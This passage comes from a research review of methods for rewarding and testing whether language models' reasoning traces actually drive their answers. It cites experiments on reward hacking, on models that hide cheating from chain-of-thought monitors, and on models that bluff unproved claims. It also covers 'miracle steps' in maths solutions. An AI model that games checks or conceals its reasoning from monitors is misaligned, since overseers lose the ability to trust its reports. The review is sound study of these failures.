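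Here $\bar{c}$ is a running average of the model's recent accuracy, $\tau$ is a threshold, and $\kappa$ sets how sharply $\alpha$ changes around that threshold. With $\tau = 0.5$ and $\kappa = 10$, for example, $\alpha$ is 0.95 when the model gets 20% of answers right and 0.05 when it gets 80% right. The model therefore learns mostly from whether its evidence supports its answer early in training, when correct answers are rare, and mostly from whether the answer is right later on.

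The total reward is the average of the citation, evidence-sensitive and final-answer rewards, or −1 if the overall format is invalid. Training uses GRPO, so every part of a trace still shares one advantage.

### The replacement test stops at the verdict

The evidence-sensitive reward comes closer than any of the citation schemes to measuring whether the model uses the evidence, because it measures the effect of changing that evidence. But it measures the effect on only one word, the verdict. The model doesn't reason again from the altered evidence, so the test doesn't show whether the inferences or the answer would have changed.

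A model could therefore get full marks by learning to recognize whether a page is on topic. It would say yes to the firm's accounts and no to the gardening page, then blame the competitor in either case. The test for a "no" verdict also rewards the model for becoming more confident in the planted passage even if it is false, because the passage only has to look relevant. A model that recognized the falsehood and kept its "no" would earn nothing.

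The answer-support score covers some of this gap, since a judge compares the answer with the cited evidence. But like DR Tulu's citation reward, it measures whether the evidence supports the answer, not whether the model used that evidence to reach it. The score also counts for less as the model improves.

The scheme may even encourage unnecessary calls. Suppose a model can answer a question correctly from memory and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If it answers at once, it gets no citation reward and no support score, so its total is 0.5/3, or about 0.17, assuming the evidence-sensitive reward is also 0 when there is no evidence to alter. If it first runs a search, outputs "yes", cites a page that happens to support the answer, and then gives the same answer, it gets at least (1 + 1)/3, or about 0.67, as long as the replacement doesn't make "yes" more likely. Rewarding a lookup is sensible when a model's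 recall is often wrong, but here the scheme rewards a call on which the answer doesn't depend.

### More accurate answers, for reasons that are hard to separate

Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on example traces written by GPT-5 in the Proof-of-Use format, then used the rewards to train it on questions from HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA. They tested it on 512 questions from each of six datasets and 125 from Bamboogle. The table shows the percentage of answers that a language model judged correct. "Imitation only" is the Proof-of-Use model before reinforcement learning.

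| Questions | DeepResearcher | DeepResearcher+ | Imitation only | Proof-of-Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 64.3 | 61.7 | 45.5 | 67.2 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 66.6 | 67.4 | 41.9 | 78.0 |
| NQ | 61.9 | 58.7 | 56.0 | 67.2 |
| TriviaQA | 85.0 | 82.1 | 60.6 | 89.6 |
| MuSiQue | 29.3 | 26.5 | 12.4 | 34.1 |
| Bamboogle | 72.8 | 70.4 | 35.2 | 74.6 |
| PopQA | 52.7 | 54.5 | 41.4 | 61.2 |

Proof-of-Use beat DeepResearcher+ on every dataset. It also led on every dataset in word overlap with the known answer, though by only 0.6 points on Bamboogle and 1.6 on TriviaQA. Some of the larger leads in the table exist because the extra tool made DeepResearcher worse on five of the seven datasets. Against the original DeepResearcher, the lead on HotpotQA falls from 5.5 points to 2.9 (about 15 questions). The lead on 2WikiMultiHopQA is much more solid, at more than 10 points over either version.

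Imitating GPT-5 can't by itself explain the results, since the model did poorly before reinforcement learning, but it may have given the later training a better start. Ma and colleagues don't report the comparison that would settle this, which is a model with the same start trained with only the ordinary rewards for format and correct answers.

Testing the verdict at two steps per trace instead of one made training steadier and the final model more accurate. Keeping the balance between support and correctness fixed, instead of letting it shift, slowed early progress and lowered the final accuracy. Without the answer-support score, training was unstable and often collapsed in its later stages. These parts of the reward therefore seem to help the model learn to answer questions. However, the changes were judged by accuracy, which can improve without the model depending more on what it retrieves.

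The model's choice of tools gives better evidence of dependence. Ma and colleagues gave both agents biomedical questions and added a tool that was useless for the task. On the BioASQ question set, DeepResearcher's score fell from 38.9 to 31.8, while the Proof-of-Use model's fell only from 45.6 to 43.9. When they replaced a search result with the word "content", the Proof-of-Use model wrote that the result was unhelpful and that it would try another tool, so at least its choice of where to look next must have depended on what the tools returned. Training had rewarded almost exactly this reaction, which makes it less surprising than it would be in a model that had not been trained on altered results.

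### Comparing each step of a search with the next

Zhou and colleagues compared neighboring parts of the trace to see whether they fit together, rather than altering the evidence. They studied several search agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, which were also in Khan and Bhuyan's experiment.

In Search-R1, the model thinks, writes a search query, and receives passages from Wikipedia, repeating these steps until it has an answer. The training reward depends on whether that answer exactly matches the known one. ReSearch likewise treats searching as part of the reasoning, and trains the model without examples of good intermediate steps.

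Zhou and colleagues define three measures of what they call faithfulness:

- *Thought and search*: whether the query follows from a gap that the model has just identified in its reasoning.
- *Information and thought*: whether the reasoning after a search makes valid use of what came back.
- *Thought and answer*: whether the last piece of reasoning supports the final answer.

A language model judges the first two. For the last, a program checks whether the answer appears word for word in the last piece of reasoning. These are the results for agents with 7 billion parameters on HotpotQA, in per cent:

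| Agent | Correct answers | Thought and search | Information and thought | Thought and answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3 | 81.7 | 56.4 | 77.4 |
| Search-R1 with format reward | 43.6 | 82.7 | 23.6 | 12.2 |
| ReSearch | 40.6 | 80.8 | 58.6 | 91.2 |

The agents mostly searched for what their reasoning called for, but in more than 40% of cases the reasoning after a search ignored the results, contradicted them or added unsupported claims. Search-R1 and ReSearch did somewhat better on the simpler questions in NQ, where their reasoning avoided these faults in 68.5% and 70.7% of cases, respectively.

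The version of Search-R1 with an additional reward for correct formatting was just as accurate as the ordinary version, but it had nearly stopped referring to the search results in its written reasoning. When Zhou and colleagues read its traces, they found that it often went straight from one set of results to the next query. It tended to keep searching until it reached the limit, and then had to answer without having worked anything out in writing.

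This agent's accuracy suggests that it was using its searches. A model that had gone through similar reinforcement learning without a search tool got 24.2% of the HotpotQA answers right. The agent with the format reward got 43.6%, so the passages must have helped with many of its answers, even though its reasoning rarely mentioned them. Whether a model writes about a result is therefore not a reliable sign of whether it used that result.

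The three measures show only whether one piece of text agrees with the next, so an accurate summary of a search result passes even if the model would have given the same answer without that result. The measure for the answer is especially easy to satisfy, because the model only has to write its answer once in its reasoning before giving it.

### Rewarding agreement between searches and thoughts

Zhou and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with rewards for two of the measures, in a scheme called VERITAS. They did not reward the match between thought and search because it was already high. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model to judge whether the reasoning used the search results properly, using 24,000 examples labeled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The trained model agreed with a human annotator on 91 of 100 test examples.

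The reward for using search results worked best alone. As reported earlier, phasing it in improved both accuracy and the use of the results. Averaged over seven datasets, it also raised the match between thought and answer from 80.8% to 86.9%, slightly above the 86.5% reached by rewarding that match directly. The match between thought and search, which was not rewarded, stayed about the same. The judge that supplied the reward also scored the trained models, so some of the gain in the use of results may come from the models learning to produce what that judge scores highly.

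Zhou and colleagues conclude that better use of evidence led to better answers. The averages fit that conclusion, but the individual datasets don't. These are the changes in percentage points after training with the reward for using search results:

| Questions | Change in proper use of results | Change in correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| NQ | +17.1 | +0.4 |
| PopQA | +12.4 | +1.3 |
| HotpotQA | +10.4 | +0.8 |
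| Bamboogle | +9.3 | +3.1 |
| TriviaQA | +7.6 | +0.9 |
| MuSiQue | +4.8 | +0.5 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | +0.5 | +4.2 |

The dataset with the largest improvement in the use of results had the smallest improvement in accuracy, and the one with the smallest improvement in use had the largest in accuracy. Bamboogle's accuracy gain is only about four questions, so 2WikiMultiHopQA is the only dataset with a sizable and reasonably dependable increase in correct answers. On that dataset, the reasoning used the search results hardly any better than before.

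The reward may have helped in another way, by teaching the model to finish working out its answer before giving it. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the share of answers that appeared in the preceding reasoning rose from 64.4% to 87.2%. But the version of Search-R1 with the format reward also improved on this dataset, from 38.1% to 41.3%, while its scores for using results and for matching its answer to its reasoning fell to 19.0% and 32.7%. A model could therefore make most of the gain there even as its written reasoning became much less consistent with both its searches and its answers.

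## Testing whether the answer depends on the written reasoning

The version of Search-R1 with a format reward used its search results while writing almost nothing about them. Conversely, a trace can be full of correct statements that have no effect on the answer. Rewarding those statements can make the trace more accurate, but that accuracy can't improve an answer that doesn't depend on the trace.

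To test whether the answer depends on the reasoning trace, researchers cut the trace short, alter a statement in it, delete the whole trace, or give it to another model. They then check whether the answer changes.

### What each test can miss

An experimenter can cut a trace short, add a cue such as "The final result is", and record the answer. If the sales trace is cut after "Sales fell 12% in 2023" and the model already names the competitor as the cause as confidently as it does at the end, the later sentences made no difference. If its confidence rises only after the trace gives the competitor's opening date, the date may be the reason. But each word a model writes also gives it another round of computation. Cutting the text removes that computation along with the information, so either loss could explain the lower confidence.

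Altering a statement leaves the length of the text about the same, so it is a better test of content. The planting probe for citations and Proof-of-Use's replacement of search results apply the same idea to sources. The test is weaker when a trace contains the same information twice, which is common. If a trace states both that sales fell 12% and that they went from £50 million to £44 million, changing the 12% may not change the answer, even though the model would have relied on it had the other sentence been missing.

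Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, deal with this by altering each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. Their *True-Thinking Score* for a step $s$ is

$$\text{TTS}(s) = \frac{|\Delta_{\text{intact}}| + |\Delta_{\text{changed}}|}{2}$$

where each $\Delta$ is the difference that altering $s$ makes to the probability of the model's original answer. Suppose altering the 12% lowers that probability from 0.90 to 0.88 when the rest of the trace is intact, and from 0.60 to 0.20 when the earlier steps are also wrong. The score is (0.02 + 0.40)/2, or 0.21. The first alteration alone would have suggested that the step hardly mattered.

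Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if it scores 0.005 or less. On the MATH benchmark, nearly 60% of the steps by Qwen3.6-35B were decorative, and about 35% of those by Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model. These percentages may be too high, because the experimenters make the model answer immediately after the step they are testing. If the model recalls a number in its first sentence but doesn't use it until the tenth, that number can't do much for an answer given after the first. Later steps did score higher on average. However, when the team deleted the lowest-scoring half of the steps from another large model's traces and had that model answer from the rest, it kept most of its accuracy, so many of the deleted steps were dispensable.

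A model's memory can also make the results hard to interpret. If the trace that gives 1991 as the year Freddie Mercury died is changed to say 1985, a model that still answers 1991 has presumably corrected it from memory. The model may still have relied on the original sentence, since the text and its memory agreed and either was enough. A model can also rely on something it never writes down. It might blame the competitor because it remembers reading that the competitor sells at half the price. Altering the trace couldn't reveal this, because the price isn't in the trace. The tests would show only that the written facts didn't decide the answer.

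Deleting the whole trace tests whether the model can answer without one, but a model that succeeds may still use the trace when it has one. If the model fails, the cause may only be the unfamiliar format. Experimenters can avoid this format problem by training a separate model to answer directly, but that does not show what the original model does with its own trace.

Giving the trace to another model tests whether the text is enough to reach the answer, not whether the first model used what it wrote. If the second model reaches the same answer, the trace probably contains enough to reach it, although a capable model can fill in missing steps from its own knowledge.

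### Two measures: causal importance and sufficiency

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, turned the first and last of these tests into scores and followed both through training. The *causal importance of reasoning*, or CIR, comes from cutting the trace short at every point. For a trace of $T$ tokens, let $p_k$ be the probability that the model gives its final answer after only the first $k$ tokens, and $p_T$ the probability after all of them. Then

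$$\text{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}(p_k, p_T)$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Here each distribution has two outcomes, the final answer or something else. The divergence is 0 when $p_k$ equals $p_T$, and with base-2 logarithms it can't exceed 1.

Suppose a model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 after the full trace. If the probability is already 0.9 after the first word, CIR is 0. If it is 0.2 for the first half of the trace and 0.9 for the second, the divergence is 0.40 for half the tokens, so CIR is 0.20. If the probability rises a tenth of the way through instead, CIR is 0.04. A model that takes its answer from one fact at the start and then adds filler therefore scores almost as low as a model that needed no fact.

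The *sufficiency of reasoning*, or SR, comes from giving the trace to another model, GPT-4o-mini. A program first deletes the answer wherever it appears word for word. GPT-4o-mini then follows the remaining text to an answer, once with the question in view and once without it:

$$\text{SR} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a_{\text{with}} = a_{\text{without}} \\ 0 & \text{if they differ} \end{cases}$$

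where $a_{\text{with}}$ and $a_{\text{without}}$ are the two answers. If the trace is complete, seeing the question should add nothing. Yu and colleagues call the measure permissive, because a trace can pass with steps missing. The formula also compares GPT-4o-mini's two answers with each other, so a trace that leads it to the same wrong answer both times would pass. (This is a looser sense of "sufficient" than the logical one.)

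### Better answers from reasoning that matters less

The team trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, and one Llama model, on 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles whose answers a program can score. The tasks include small sudokus, rotating a grid of numbers, and counting the 1s in a binary number. The team trained each model on one task at a time, using GRPO and rewarding only the answer.

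Accuracy improved, but for Qwen2.5-3B, CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks, CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was almost fixed before it wrote any reasoning. For a small sudoku, the model wrote a single sentence of reasoning, which said it would make sure that every row, column and square contained each digit once. The trained Llama model's trace for another number puzzle was "reasoning process here", the placeholder text from its prompt.

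Yu and colleagues suspected that the models could solve these puzzles without written reasoning, so they trained a second set to answer directly. On tasks where CIR and SR had both ended below 0.15, the models trained to reason were on average 5.3 points less accurate than the models trained to answer directly. On the other tasks, they were 18 points more accurate. This is good evidence that CIR and SR reflect whether written reasoning improves accuracy.

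Gains in accuracy were a weak predictor of whether a model's answers had come to depend more on its written reasoning. The correlation between the two was 0.17, which could easily be chance. For SR it was 0.57, but both measures rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. KnowRL and FSPO were judged largely by their final answers, and these results show that final answers can improve while the model depends less on its written reasoning.

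Small puzzles may exaggerate the problem, since harder questions are more difficult to answer immediately. On the hardest problems in MATH, the same training raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. But a trace can influence the answer more and still be wrong. In the paper's example, the problem asks for the area between two V-shaped lines, which is a square with an area of 4.5. The trained model described a nonexistent triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, and calculated its area, which is also 4.5.

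### Teaching and rewarding reasoning that matters

Next, the team took eight tasks on which both measures had ended near zero and had the model imitate a few worked solutions by o3-mini, a stronger model, before reinforcement learning. The worked solutions included the reasoning but not the separate final answer. These are the approximate values at the end of training:

| Worked solutions imitated first | CIR | SR |
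|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy stopped at about 30% without the worked solutions and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. Two examples were enough to keep SR from collapsing, which suggests that the model had rarely produced usable reasoning for these tasks on its own, so the reward had little to reinforce. The gain in accuracy fits the anchoring argument, but o3-mini's solutions also showed the model how to do the tasks, so greater reliance on the trace can't explain all of the gain.

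Rewarding the two measures directly gives a cleaner comparison, because it tells the model nothing new about the task. Yu and colleagues added either CIR or SR to the reward for the answer:

$$R = R_{\text{answer}} + \alpha\,\text{SR} \qquad \text{or} \qquad R = R_{\text{answer}} + \beta\,\text{CIR}$$

Rewarding either measure, by setting $\alpha$ or $\beta$ to 1, raised both and left final accuracy about the same. A model could inflate SR by copying the question into its trace, since GPT-4o-mini would then have the question both times. To check for this, the team also deleted paraphrases of the question, and the improvement remained.

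So these models relied more on their traces without becoming more accurate. Some of the printed traces suggest why. One task asks for the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. A model rewarded for CIR filled two lists with arbitrary numbers, such as 992 and 210, and concluded that the answer was 557. A model rewarded for SR worked out that two approaches would each take ten swaps, then gave −1 as the minimum "because both scenarios require the same number of swaps".

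A factuality reward can make statements true without making the model use them, while a CIR reward can make the model use statements that are false. Adding the two wouldn't fully solve the problem, because CIR is a single score for the whole trace. If the answer depended only on the competitor's opening date, the remark about Leeds would still earn its factual reward. A scheme could instead alter each checked statement separately and reward only those that affect the answer, much as MAVEN does for passages, but that would take at least one more run of the model for every statement.

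### Vestigial reasoning

According to the *vestigial reasoning* hypothesis, a model may keep writing reasoning that it doesn't use because training can reinforce text just for appearing alongside a rewarded answer. The name compares such text to a vestigial organ, which a species still inherits after the organ has lost its function.

Suppose a model answers a question eight times and gets four right, so the correct answers have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. A remark appears in three of the correct responses and one of the wrong ones. The average advantage of the responses containing it is (3 − 1)/4, or +0.5, so training makes the remark more common. This calculation is the same whether the remark led to the right answers or the model tends to make it on subjects it knows well.

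Later the model may learn to produce the answer directly. Once all eight responses are correct, every advantage is zero, so the reward doesn't push the model to drop the remark. Its trace then partly reflects what used to accompany correct answers. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a formal way to measure pressures like these, which make a trait more or less common during training.

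The low-CIR tasks only partly fit the hypothesis. The models kept writing traces they didn't need, but not always in full. Some traces that had stopped mattering shrank to a sentence or a placeholder, and across tasks, shorter traces tended to have lower CIR and SR.

A reward for checked facts would make reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on more likely to survive training. Suppose the model now answers the sales question correctly every time without needing a trace. Under KnowRL's factual reward, a response that still includes "the head office is in Leeds" scores higher than one with no facts, so training preserves a sentence that has no effect on the answer. This follows from the formula, and a cut-off or alteration test before and after such training would show how often it happens.

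Penalizing length doesn't necessarily remove the useless parts of a trace first. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B to write shorter traces, and the average trace on GPQA Diamond fell from 71 sentences to 24. The density of passages that changed the probability of the model's answer by at least 10 percentage points was 29.0% before training and 26.4% after. The difference is within the margin of error, but the density should have risen sharply if the penalty had mainly removed unused text.

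### The cost of putting pressure on the trace

Besides checking the answer, people read traces to catch a model that is cheating or planning something harmful. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) argues that developers may have to forgo strong training pressure on the trace, even where it would help, because a model can learn to misbehave without writing about it, and this is hard to detect. The paper calls the benefit they give up a "monitorability tax".

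Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a small training run, not part of any production model, that put such pressure on the trace. Over the run, terms related to reward hacking became 61% less frequent, while the share of reward hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Penalizing a model for admitting shortcuts gives it an incentive to hide them, because a model that takes a shortcut scores better if it keeps quiet. A reward for stating facts doesn't obviously create the same incentive, since it gives the model no direct reason to hide anything.

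There is also evidence that some rewards on the trace make it more informative. Anwar and colleagues reward a trace for how much it reveals about the output that follows. The model writes $n$ traces for the same prompt, each with its own output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after trace $k$. The reward for trace $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{L_i}\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

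where $\bar{p}_i$ is the average of $p_{i1}$ to $p_{in}$, and $L_i$ is the length of output $i$ in tokens. In effect, this tests what happens when another trace takes the place of the original. If the model would blame the competitor with a probability of 0.8 after any of its traces, the reward is 0. If the probability is 0.8 after this trace but averages 0.4 over all of them, the reward for a one-token answer is log 2, or about 0.69. A second term discourages the model from changing which outputs follow a given trace, so that it can't easily invent a private code.

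They tried this on a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that they had trained to cheat on programming tests and to hide it from a monitor reading its traces. The share of programs that cheated fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the monitor's success rate at spotting the remaining cheats rose from 1.4% to 37.4%. Rewarding the model just for writing traces of about the same length raised that success rate to only 3.9%.

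The evidence that answers depend on the trace is more mixed. Dependence increased in the programming experiment, but not on three sets of harmful requests. For the ordinary GPT-OSS-120B on GPQA Diamond, the share of traces with at least one passage that clearly affected the answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, well within the margin of error, while the traces grew from 71 to 115 sentences. Anwar and colleagues also leave open whether the gains would survive further training.

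The success of this reward doesn't show that factuality rewards are safe, because it is based on the connection between a trace and its output, whereas a factuality reward is based on content. Many factuality rewards also indirectly penalize a model for admitting that it made an assumption. If a model writes "I couldn't find the 2023 figure, so I'll assume sales fell 12%", a checker may count the 12% as an unsupported claim. When the reward is the share of supported claims, the model can raise its score by deleting the sentence while still relying on the assumption.

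The experiments with KnowRL, FSPO and FaithRL reported accuracy, refusals and support, which can't show whether models began to hide their guesses. The documented harms of rewarding support are padding, copying and omission. These rewards might also cause concealment of the kind Google measured. To find out, researchers would need to similarly count how many assumptions a model makes and how many it mentions, before and after training.

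Rewarding the answer instead of the trace may still make bad behavior harder to see in the trace. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* reports two ways this can happen. First, a model that learns to write safe-looking answers may start to write safe-looking traces as well. Second, because a safe-looking trace makes a safe-looking answer more likely, rewarding the answer also reinforces the trace that came before it.

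## Claims that no checker covers

A trace can determine the answer and still contain claims that nobody has verified. Some go unverified because checking them costs too much. Someone could phone every customer who left the firm to find out whether they went to the competitor, but few training schemes could afford to do that for every trace. Other claims, such as "so the competitor caused the fall", go unverified because no lookup could settle them, whatever the budget. A solver could check that inference if the premises were in logical notation.

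### Spot checks

When checking is costly, a reviewer can check a few steps at random. If a trace has $N$ steps, $f$ of them faulty, and the reviewer checks $k$, the chance of catching at least one fault is

$$1 - \binom{N-f}{k} \Big/ \binom{N}{k}$$

If a reviewer checks 3 randomly chosen steps in a 10-step trace with 3 faulty steps, the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − 35/120, or about 71%. If the model pads the trace to 30 steps with true but useless statements, the chance falls to 1 − 2925/4060, or about 28%, and the reviewer would have to check ten steps to get back above 71%. Padding therefore makes faults harder to find, as well as raising the share of supported claims.

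A larger penalty can make up for a lower chance of catching the faults. If the model earns 1 point when it gets away with them, a penalty of just over 0.41 points is enough to deter them when the chance of a catch is 71%, but the penalty has to be about 2.6 points when the chance is 28%.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, tested resource-intensive checks in real training. Qwen3-4B wrote programs for a lightweight check that it could fool by supplying its own test function. The full tests exposed the trick, but the team ran them on at most about a third of the programs that passed the lightweight check. A program normally received a reward of 3.5 for passing and 0.5 for failing, but one caught cheating received −2.5.

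At the start, 24.2% of the programs cheated. When the team chose programs or whole groups to audit at random, cheating rose to between 36% and 56% late in training. When it audited the groups with the fewest passing programs first, cheating fell to near zero within about ten steps in all three runs, with about half as many audits. This worked better because an uncaught cheat does the most damage where passes are rare. In a group of 16, GRPO gives a program an advantage of 3.75 if it alone passes and 0.97 if it is one of eight that pass.

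The penalty for cheating mattered as much as the choice of which groups to audit. Suppose four programs in a group of 16 cheat and the other twelve fail. If the audit catches the four and gives them the same 0.5 as the failures, all 16 rewards are equal and every advantage is zero, so training neither rewards nor discourages the cheating. When caught programs got 0.5 rather than a lower score, auditing the groups with the fewest passes worked no better than auditing random groups.

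Checking facts doesn't help if the faults are in claims that no check covers. If three of an argument's ten steps are faulty inferences and the other seven are true facts, a reviewer who checks only the facts will never catch a fault, however often they repeat the checks.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves a general version of this for checkers that accept every correct response and possibly some wrong ones. It compares two cases with the same checker, one where every accepted response is correct and one where some are wrong. The checker gives the same verdicts in both, so the training records are the same, and no monitor that uses only those records can distinguish the two cases. For the same reason, no correction based only on the records can guarantee fewer accepted errors without losing correct responses. Audits that reveal whether a response is correct can distinguish the two cases. Li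 and colleagues had such an audit for their programs, but there may be none for a claim about why sales fell.

### Claims that a check can only refute

Between these cases are claims that a check can refute but not confirm. A failed test proves that a program has a bug, but a passed test doesn't prove that it has none. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how much a pass was worth for answers by two Qwen3 models:

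| Check | Passing answers that were wrong | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Public tests, on three sets of coding problems | 20% to 67% | 82% to 91% |
| Format and domain rules for logic puzzles | 73% to 78% | 35% to 56% |
| The model looking for errors in its own olympiad solutions | 44% to 46% | 9% to 13% |

The model rejected very few of its own olympiad solutions, but when it did, it was right at least 95% of the time.

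Xu and colleagues therefore train only on rejections, making rejected responses less likely without directly rewarding those that pass. The penalty is stronger when more of the group has passed, since the model then has plausible alternatives to move towards. For Qwen3-4B, the average share of problems solved in at least one of 16 attempts rose from 46.9% to 52.9%, compared with 48.9% under GRPO. On the olympiad problems, where there were few rejections to learn from, the method beat GRPO by 0.9 points with the smaller model and did slightly worse with the larger one. Solving more problems within 16 attempts doesn't mean that a single answer is more reliable.

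### When an unproved claim pays

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, studied settings where a model is rewarded for a claim without proof, while the honest alternative is rewarded only if it succeeds. In one task, the model sees a short Python function and says whether it is correct. It can answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can confirm. Or it can answer "correct" and give no evidence. The reward for "buggy" is $r$ if the function fails on the given input and 0 if it doesn't. The reward for "correct" is always $b$, so the model can bluff on a buggy function and still be rewarded.

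A second task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. The model says whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. If it says the conclusion follows, it earns 1 with a valid proof and $b$ without one. When the conclusion doesn't follow, the honest answer is to say so, which earns $r$ only if the model also correctly lists everything that does follow. In the third task, school mathematics, the model can say "I don't know" for a sure reward or risk an answer.

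If an honest attempt succeeds with probability $p$, it earns $pr$ on average. Training should therefore favor honesty when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

Suppose a model can find a failing input 70% of the time, and a bluff earns a reward of 1. If a failing input earns 1.2, the expected reward for trying to find one is 0.84 times the reward for bluffing, so training favors the bluff even though the model could usually have proved the truth. If a failing input earns 2, the ratio is 1.4 and training should favor honesty.

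This simple rule ignores the functions that really are correct. Training on those teaches the model to answer "correct", and the habit spills over to buggy functions. The fuller condition is

$$\frac{\tilde{p}\,r}{b} > 1 + \kappa$$

where $\kappa$ measures the spillover and $\tilde{p}$ is the success rate, weighted towards functions on which the model still gives both answers. As the model settles on its answers for correct functions, $\kappa$ shrinks and the simple rule takes over. (Bottman and Oblomkov left out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would move the threshold.)

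A run counts as collapsed if the model gives the honest answer at most 20% of the time at the end, and as surviving if it does so at least 60% of the time. The table shows the ratios nearest the threshold at which every run collapsed or every run survived. Two of the Datalog models had extra training that rewarded only valid proofs and lists.

| Task and starting model | $p$ | All collapsed at | All survived at |
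|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, shorter proofs | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, longer proofs | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| The same, after extra training | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse, which is a good result for a rule with no fitted constants. But many of these entries come from a single run, and the gaps for code are wide. At a ratio of 1.25, the honesty of both code models first fell almost to zero and was still recovering when training ended.

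Some runs that started with a ratio slightly below 1 survived because the model got better at producing evidence. On the shorter Datalog problems at 0.95, honesty fell and then recovered to between 68% and 85% in all four runs. The success rate rose from 0.77 to about 0.86, which lifted the current ratio above 1. As a control, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded honest answers at random, with the same average reward at the start. Below the threshold, all nine of these control runs collapsed, while five of the nine matching runs with a real check survived. Checking the evidence improved it, much as expected from the anchoring argument, but did not make the unproved claim more trustworthy.

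Raising the reward for honesty helps only up to a point. At a ratio of 3, the two code models recognized 45% and 52% of correct functions as correct, down from 80% and 74% before training. At a ratio of 2, they did about as well as before training.

A better approach is to raise the model's success rate first. On the longer Datalog problems, the model with extra training stayed at least 67% honest in three runs at a payoff of $r/b = 1.39$. Without the extra training, honesty fell to between 4% and 15% before ending no higher than 47%.

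Bottman and Oblomkov also have evidence that the collapsed models still contained information about which conclusions followed, even though their answers no longer reflected it. Before training, they fitted a simple classifier to tell from the Datalog model's internal activations whether a conclusion followed. In ten collapsed models, the same classifier still ranked a random pair of problems correctly 92% to 99% of the time.

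These were small models, and their reward deliberately favored bluffs. A scheme that rewards answers and checked facts could create a milder version of the same choice. The unchecked claim "the competitor caused the fall" is rewarded whenever the evaluator accepts the answer, while "the customers who left went to the competitor" might fail a lookup.

### Miracle steps

In mathematics, the unproved claim can be a single line in the middle of a solution. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, had four annotators examine solutions by a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on an outcome reward. All the solutions reached the right answer through unsound reasoning:

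| Flaw | Example | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Skipping a precondition | Dividing by $x$ without ruling out $x = 0$ | 34 |
| Numerical coincidence | Cancelling the 6s in 16/64 to get 1/4 | 22 |
| Generalizing from a few cases | Testing $n$ = 1, 2 and 3, then claiming the rule for all $n$ | 21 |
| Miracle step | Suddenly writing the correct $x = 1003$ after a confused derivation | 21 |
| Unverified assumption | Assuming that a triangle is equilateral | 18 |
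| Harmless error | Finding −5 instead of 5 when the question asks for the absolute value | 15 |

A check on intermediate results wouldn't catch a miracle step, because its result, $x = 1003$, is correct. A scheme that gives credit for correct intermediate answers would even reward the step.

The model may have remembered the answer. Mang and colleagues made it answer without any reasoning and collected its 64 most likely answers to each problem. These included the correct answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% of those with other flaws. On AIME problems, where answers range from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the correct answer only about 6% of the time. The team calls memorization a likely contributor but accepts that the link is only a correlation.

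To discourage these flaws, Mang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a rubric for each training problem, with criteria such as justifying each step or proving that no cases are missing. A small model trained to imitate Gemini's scores then marked each solution from 0 to 10 against the problem's rubric. Using this score as the reward cut the number of miracle steps in the test solutions from 175 to 50. On AIME 2024, the share of problems with at least one correct and sound solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. Harmless errors rose from 67 to 118, probably because the solutions were longer and more detailed.

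Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the training scores and judged the final solutions, so the model may partly have learned to match Gemini's preferences. A human check showed no sign that Gemini favored the rubric-trained model. Among solutions with correct answers that the scoring model rated 10 out of 10, 17.6% still had unsound reasoning.

### Guessing an answer and then verifying it

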